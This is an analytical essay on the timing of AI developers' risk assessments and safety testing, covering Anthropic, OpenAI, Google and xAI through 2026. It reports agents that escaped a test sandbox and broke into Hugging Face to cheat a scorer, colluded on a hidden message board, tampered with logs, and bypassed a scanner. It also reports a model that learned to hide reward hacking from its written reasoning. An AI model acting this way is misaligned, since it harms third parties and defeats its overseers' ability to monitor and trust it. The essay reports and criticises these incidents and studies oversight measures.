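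The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) reported much higher scores than Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Before giving its staff wide access to an early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, which it had not done for earlier models. That is a short time compared with the month or so that its previous policy had allowed for a full assessment of dangerous abilities.

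By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had sections on how the company reviews models before internal deployment and how it monitors and isolates them during training and testing. The report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, but it covered the period only up to 15 July, so the public learned of the model's risks at least a month after it entered internal use.

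In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats that rating. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and says that METR, an outside tester, found results consistent with its assessment.

The report also disclosed a failure that no test of a model would have found. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. These filters were among the ASL-3 protections, and the stricter version 2.2 was in force for most of that period, so a firm written rule had not ensured that the safeguard was working. The disclosure is also a point in favour of Risk Reports, since the public learned of the failure from one.

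Outside review has tended to come late. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report. Opus 4.6, the main model in that section, had been in use for about three months by then. The review still had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with an updated review.

System cards and Risk Reports would not normally record a decision made before a training run. A system card describes a model that has already been trained, and the required parts of a Risk Report cover models in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents whether Anthropic forecast the abilities of Opus 4 or Mythos Preview before training them, or whether anyone considered not training them.

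### The training run Anthropic delayed

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). He said Anthropic needed more time to protect its technology against theft and make its models behave more reliably. He called the delay a precaution and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects continued.

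Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

Some coverage confused the delay to training with a delay to release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a postponed release, but the passage it quotes from Amodei is about two other decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company therefore held models back at the training, internal use and release stages in the same period.

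The delay to training is a clear case of addressing risks early, because Anthropic is improving its security before there are any new weights to steal. It is less clear whether Anthropic also assessed the planned model, since neither IANS nor Nolan mentions a forecast of its abilities. The decision is a gate in that someone with authority delayed the run. But Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic itself decides how much progress is enough.

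The decision also bears on the argument from competition, because Anthropic delayed its run without waiting for its competitors, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than the pause that might follow if a company couldn't secure a dangerous model. Still, a company that can delay a run by six weeks could presumably promise in advance to do so under certain conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he is now convinced that developers need to slow down.

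Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop their successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Researchers can examine the finished model during the wait. This would serve as a pre-training assessment of the successor, based on much better evidence than a forecast from small models. But 14 days is about half the time Anthropic's policy once allowed for a full assessment.

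## OpenAI's 2026 breach during testing and the reviews it now requires

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, so a developer may have reason to delay a training run or restrict its own staff. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that developers and outside testers, including METR, had focused too much on tests just before release.

Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR accepts that this approach makes sense for AI if most of the harm comes from malicious users or very wide use. But testing before release doesn't help if someone has already stolen the model or an employee has secretly misused it. The model might also pursue goals its developer never intended during training, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

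Training is also harder to undo than use. A developer can stop customers or staff from misusing a model by withdrawing their access, but a thief could still steal the weights, even if the developer never releases the model or runs it again. The developer could delete the weights, but it has usually spent too much on training to do so lightly.

METR wanted developers to forecast what a planned model could do, and not to build it if their safeguards would be inadequate. It also wanted them to secure their existing models' weights before developing more powerful ones, and at the very least to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary. In early 2025 its argument rested mostly on hypothetical harms, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked for a real example.

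### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, for internal use only, could find and exploit security flaws. Staff ran both as agents in a test environment without direct internet access and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of this environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into its systems to get them.

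OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. A week later, it added that the research model was a prototype it had never meant to release. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A policy that required tests only before release would not have applied to this model.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that the trouble began well before July:

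| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left messages for one another, and some reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took control of a shared internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
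| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents made the service fail | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Did not notice until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice until 19 July |
| 19–21 July | | Detected suspicious activity, contacted Hugging Face and told the public |

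Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity on its own side.

OpenAI carried out the main investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, also spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on how the agents behaved and why. The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, almost all from 7 to 13 July, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

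About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents tried to tamper with logs to hide their cheating, but the investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

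This was a real case of models pursuing an aim their developer did not intend. They were only trying to pass a test, but the damage came from how far they went to pass it.

OpenAI did not pay for the outside investigation, which makes it more credible, but the agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes and the earlier events in training. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but has to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them.

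OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. It calculates that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, when an attack is easier to catch.

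These early signals are the most useful part of the case for judging when developers should assess risk. By the end of May, someone at OpenAI had seen agents in training break the rules on internet access. In June, staff linked an alert to agents misusing an internal service and let the test continue. OpenAI had much of the information it needed but did too little about it. OpenAI also reports that the research agents were in training while the message board and internet access were available, and that such agents later found a new way to communicate after staff rebuilt the service. It does not say the training caused this, but a fault in a training environment could plausibly teach a model a habit that appears later in tests.

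The breach also complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because it happened during a safety test. To measure hacking ability, OpenAI removed safeguards and encouraged the models to attack, which is safe only if the test environment can contain them. A developer therefore needs a rough upper bound on a model's hacking ability before running the test. OpenAI says its restrictions reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but it evidently underestimated that threat.

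eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI also said it had paused the internal deployment of another new model, built for long tasks, after incidents including one in which the model deliberately worked around a scanner.

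### What OpenAI's framework required during training

OpenAI already had rules for dangerous models under development. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, compared with every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed its separate thresholds for deploying a model and for training it further.

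The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has no fixed interval. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and defines two levels of danger in each, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. OpenAI had therefore accepted the core of METR's argument for the most dangerous models.

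A model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

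The fairer reading is that OpenAI must both specify the standard and meet it before that halt can end, because the framework also requires safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Read literally, though, the rule could let OpenAI end the halt once it has specified the standard. OpenAI decides which reading applies. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The rule also applies only once a model has reached the danger level, so, like Anthropic's old promise to pause, it lets the company start training and discover the first dangerous model by testing it.

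Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed this threshold. There is a good case for that view, since the agents were given only a test to pass, and they planned and carried out an attack on a real company without human guidance. A defender of OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened enough target, or that the attack combined familiar techniques. The definition does not settle either point. OpenAI later said a different model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, so it had not designated the research prototype Critical.

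OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that responds to Californian and EU law, does little to close the gap. It covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight, so it might well not cover a prototype undergoing tests. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment, but in September it was still using that framework's Critical threshold.

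### The forecast for Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

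OpenAI acted on an upper bound 25 days before it had a firm answer, and the bound proved right. If it had waited for certainty, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls during those weeks.

But OpenAI based this forecast on preliminary tests of Astra itself, so the model already existed and was capable enough to worry its testers. The forecast shows that early tests can give useful warning, but not that OpenAI predicted Astra's abilities before training it, as it had predicted GPT-4's loss.

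The company also slowed development rather than halting it. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new security requirements and continued, while many other tasks remained paused. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and continuing this work was consistent with the framework if the safeguards for it were adequate. Outsiders can't tell whether they were, because OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

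### Two pauses in training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described the company's wider response. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened their training environments and monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, during which it would run smaller training experiments to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

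OpenAI came closest to assessing risk before training when it held back its largest planned run. It wanted evidence from smaller runs before deciding whether to go ahead, but did not say how much would be enough. The hold also applied to a later phase of training, when a pre-trained model presumably already existed and someone could have stolen it.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it generates each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing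 used to run the models it watches, a substantial increase that a company in a close race would be tempted to cut.

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its earlier monitoring. On 18 August it wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs. In its technical report eight days later, it wrote that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research work. If the second account is more accurate, monitoring was weakest in research work, where the agents first broke the rules.

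There was also some confusion about who was responsible for assessing severe risks. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety.

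The new system soon faced a test when, on 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's later disclosures. Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

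Detection took 15 minutes, down from 11 days in July, but the response took two and a half hours. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, OpenAI's August rule called for a pause within about half an hour unless staff could show that it was a false alarm, which it wasn't. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That helps only if the delay came from carrying out the decision rather than making it. The more useful change may be that a run now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

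OpenAI announced the pause about eight days after it began. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported the announcement on the same day as a set of new training guidelines.

### Safety documents, dissent and vetoes

Those guidelines, which OpenAI dates to 28 September, come closest to a standing rule on when training may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

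According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the document must cover how training will discourage bad behaviour and how the company will contain and monitor the model. For example, the training team should look for faulty practice tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises when it is in a test. The team must keep records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter.

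Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to answer it. The document then goes to the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every run it affects. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

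Suppose a team wants to continue training a model that has become much better at hacking. The team argues in its document that the test environment will contain the model because no earlier model escaped. The dissent is that the earlier models were weaker and nobody has tested the environment against this one. The team must now run that test or explain why it is unnecessary, and the head of safety can stop the run if the answer is poor. In June, by contrast, on-call staff advised that a worrying test could continue, and nobody had to make a written case for continuing.

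The veto is stronger than the 2025 framework's procedure, which let leadership reject the safety group's advice. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the research leader may be reviewing a run that their own department wants. The guidelines are meant to correct for this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. That may help, but a manager whose bonus depends on both safety and progress still has mixed incentives.

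OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour. It was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they describe a procedure the company wants to follow and are not evidence that any particular run has passed it.

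### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model from release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Researchers may also use them on a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The company now trains frontier models offline and has its strongest models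 continually look for ways out of containment.

Internal deployment gives a model much more freedom, which may include access to the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this greatly changes the risk. Before internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying records of real coding work. It also adds filters to block help with hacking and biological weapons. The tests meet METR's minimum demand for testing before wide internal use, although METR asked specifically for tests of dangerous abilities.

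However, the July breach would have happened before the first of these reviews. The research model was being tested in a contained environment, and a review before internal deployment can't prevent an escape during research. The relevant protections at that stage are stronger containment, faster monitoring and the safety documents for reinforcement learning.

### How much of this comes before training

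The new measures start at different points:

| Measure | Earliest point at which it applies |
|---|---|
| More examples of good behaviour in the data, and filtering of harmful synthetic data | Before or during pre-training |
| Safety document, dissent and vetoes | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues |
| Monitoring of tool use | During reinforcement learning and tests |
| First review between stages | Before internal deployment |
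| Second review between stages | Before release |

The changes to the pre-training data come earliest. They address a risk, much as Tice and colleagues did by adding texts about well-behaved AI systems, but they don't assess how dangerous the planned model will be. None of the other measures requires a decision on whether to start pre-training.

Concentrating on reinforcement learning makes sense when the worry is misbehaviour, because reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training, may let a model use tools and reward it for getting results in ways nobody intended. The argument is weaker for theft, because a developer that waits until reinforcement learning to assess whether its security is adequate already has a pre-trained model worth stealing.

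Even for reinforcement learning, the wording may not require a safety case before training starts. 卜 reports that documentation is necessary before a run starts or continues, while OpenAI's own introduction refers only to continuing one. On the narrower reading, a team could start a run and write its safety case afterwards. The safety case would still be useful, since early results would improve the evidence, but it would be an assessment during training.

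The larger weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard, gathers most of the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. The board's safety committee can see the safety cases, and the guidelines call for giving auditors enough access to check them. Wallstreetcn reported on 23 September that OpenAI would also allow outside organisations to assess safety during training and development. These are real improvements, but none gives an outsider the power to stop a run. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI does support binding security rules for all developers.

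Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's staff decided how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it and how quickly to resume work after a partial fix. The group argues that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about these decisions, and that OpenAI's non-profit parent is accountable for them. If so, OpenAI is not entirely free to judge its own decisions, although the attorneys general can probably act only after something has gone wrong.

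Others have since agreed with METR. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute said that risks now emerge during development. The following month, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These opinions can't establish how dangerous the models are. The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

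## Short or late safety testing at release: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Commercial pressure on safety work is easiest to see just before release, when the model is finished and further testing delays the product. In 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of giving in to that pressure with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The criticism often treated three different failures as one.

A company tests late if it runs the tests when people are already using the model. Its testing is too short if it finishes before release but doesn't give testers enough time to find what they are looking for. It publishes late if it releases the model before the test results. Late publication need not endanger anyone if the tests were good, but until the results appear, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were good or whether the company ran them at all.

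### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

Testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, OpenAI's staff and outside groups had just days to test its newest models, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week.

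Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites someone familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said testers discovered dangerous abilities two months in. A one-week test would have ended before then. The same person said OpenAI was "just not prioritising public safety at all".

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

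This is a reasonable answer for dangers OpenAI already knew about. GPT-4's testers had to work out what such a model could do, whereas by 2025 the company had question sets that a computer could run and mark in hours. Automation helps much less with an ability nobody has written questions for, because people still have to explore the model to find it. The remark about GPT-4 suggests that this can take months.

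The two figures may also measure slightly different things. Six months was the most time anyone had with GPT-4, while "days" describes what some groups had with later models. OpenAI also knew more about o3 in advance because it had already tested o1, an earlier model of the same kind. The reported times are not far outside the Frontier Model Forum's estimate of a few days to a couple of weeks for closer testing, though OpenAI is a member of the forum.

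TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, an outside tester speaking on the record, assessed o3 and the smaller o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent software. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so a short test is likely to understate what a model can do. A repost of the article, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, includes TechCrunch's later clarification that METR had not meant it had less time than with o1. METR's comment is therefore evidence that testing was brief, but not that testing time was shrinking. For GPT-4.5, released that February, METR had received an earlier checkpoint one week before release.

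Some complaints were about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to training versions of its models to do as well as possible at dangerous tasks, such as work on biological weapons, to see how bad misuse could get. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. For example, the safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

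A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it later changed. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Testing a checkpoint lets testers start sooner but leaves the last changes untested. A company can address this by testing a checkpoint at length and repeating the most important tests on the final version.

The o3 case is good evidence of brief testing, though much of that evidence comes secondhand from anonymous sources. OpenAI published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* on launch day, 16 April 2025, so publication wasn't late. By then, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and concluded that neither model reached the High level in any category. None of these accounts identifies a danger in o3 that longer tests would have found.

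### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat its rivals on standard benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no safety results with the model. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, the company had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

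Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the card had only a brief section on safety, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google had found significant improvements in areas including hacking, but none that it considered dangerous yet.

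In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI published their letter and makes the same accusation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the first card lacked detail on outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

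Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But the company also told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after 25 March, by which time the public already had it. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, but it is unclear when they did their testing.

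The case therefore shows that Google published its test results late and that one important outside body tested the model late, but not that Google's own tests were late. Doshi's statement that those tests came before the release is plausible. But a company with finished results could have published them with the model, so the delay gave outsiders some reason to doubt how complete the tests were.

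Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments is less clear than the letter suggests. The commitments require companies to assess a model before deploying it, which Google says it did, and they set no deadline for publishing the results. Google's position looks weaker under its 2023 White House pledge to publish reports for all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that this pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro.

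If a company can call a release to hundreds of millions of people an experiment, it can postpone whatever it promised to do at deployment. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for its reports, and to name each outside tester and give the dates of the tests. Those dates would let outsiders tell whether Google tested late or only published late. Google DeepMind's current framework still allows low-risk trials before the full assessment.

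### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The presenters did not mention this, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked what tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer his questions without a report.

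Users soon found two problems with Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", which had become a meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop both. Tests completed before 8 July could hardly have caught the first problem, since the meme did not exist yet. Testers could probably have found the second by asking a few political questions.

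xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, although TIME was still reporting on 29 August that there was no safety report. The results were serious enough that they should have come out sooner. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's service for developers and 71% in the web version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. It also beat experts at finding errors in biological laboratory procedures. xAI described the model's biology as its area of highest concern and had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

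xAI does not state in the card when it switched those filters on. The results are for the versions available to customers in August, so they can't show how well protected the model was in July. They can't show when xAI ran the tests, either. Grok 4 is clearly a case of late publication, while brief or late testing remains possible but unproven.

Developers can add some safeguards as late as the day of release and change them afterward. One example is xAI's main protection against dishonesty in Grok 4, a set of written instructions that the model receives with each conversation. According to the card, Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on the MASK test, within xAI's own limit of 50%. xAI also reports filtering its data for quality and safety before training, but gives no detail about what it removed.

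### The image scandal of January 2026

In early January 2026, users of X had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. xAI first restricted image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Days later, after regulators in several countries had intervened, it said it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

xAI had already recognised part of this danger. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, the company described filters that rejected requests for several kinds of harmful material, including child sexual abuse material. It measured refusals mainly with a set of single requests that broke its safety policy. A language model could do well on that test while an image tool connected to it had far weaker limits.

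The scandal, sometimes cited as another example of poor testing, is better evidence that xAI failed to address a risk. It doesn't show whether xAI tested the image tool, because the company could have known about the problem and released the tool anyway. xAI imposed limits within days of the outcry, so it could presumably have imposed them before launch.

### How competition shortens tests

The people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. One of them, who knew about the o3 tests, said of the technology that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Windows Central reported that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run the tests. Planning a launch before testing makes it hard for a company to act on a bad result.

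Google was in a hurry too. When it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users, it wrote on X that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

None of this shows how much competition shortens testing, and tests would have become faster anyway as companies automated them. But competition clearly gives companies a reason to keep testing from delaying a launch. Suppose a company expects to be ahead of its competitors for ten weeks after it finishes training a model. Eight weeks of testing would use up most of that lead, and two weeks would use up a fifth. If the company ran the first six weeks of an eight-week testing program on checkpoints during post-training, testing would delay the launch by only two weeks.

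Competition therefore gives developers a reason to test earlier as well as a reason to test less. The final two weeks still matter, because post-training may have changed the model. If developers announced before training how long they would test, as Belfield proposed, any later cut would be visible.

### What changed in later releases

Companies have mostly become quicker to publish. The table includes two other OpenAI releases from early 2025, Deep Research and GPT-4.1. TIME reported the delay for Deep Research, a tool that researches questions on the web, and Nolan covered GPT-4.1.

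| Model | Release | First safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | February 2025 | After 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned; OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | After six weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Same month |
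| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Safety post the same day, full report the same month |

OpenAI appears to have spent longer on GPT-6 Astra than the times reported for o3, since 25 days passed between its first warning about the model's hacking ability and its conclusion on 1 September 2026. But it began rolling out the model within about a week of that conclusion, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore had little time to examine the conclusion before customers had the model.

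A dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was about safeguards rather than tests. Tests had found the model's hacking ability, and it was the first OpenAI model to reach the High level in that area. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the protections against misalignment that its framework required at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI disputed that the framework required them in this case.

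xAI's record is mixed. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September 2025, the company stated that it had tested the model before release, which it had not made clear for Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, it reused the refusal test from Grok 4, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). That saves time and makes the two models easy to compare. But Grok 4 had already answered practically none of the harmful requests in the test, so a good score on it months later reveals little about new weaknesses.

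xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, has since changed the emphasis of its model cards. It says the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to describe the model's capabilities so that readers know where it is most useful. For Grok 4.6, the company reports results on the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. This avoids leaving last-minute changes untested, but it also means that the reported tests could start only when the model was finished.

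Google's reporting has changed the most. It published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the month it released the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next major model on 30 September 2026, and *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that cybersecurity defenders would get it first. Google published its safety post two hours after Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October.

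Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, compared with six or eight for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. This gives outsiders far more to check, though length doesn't guarantee quality. The defenders may still have had the model for up to two weeks before the public could read about its risks, but giving them a head start was itself a safety measure.

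### A fault in a Google training run

Google's material on Argon also contains some of the most specific public evidence of safety work on the training process. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which is when a model gets a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning reward hacking there.

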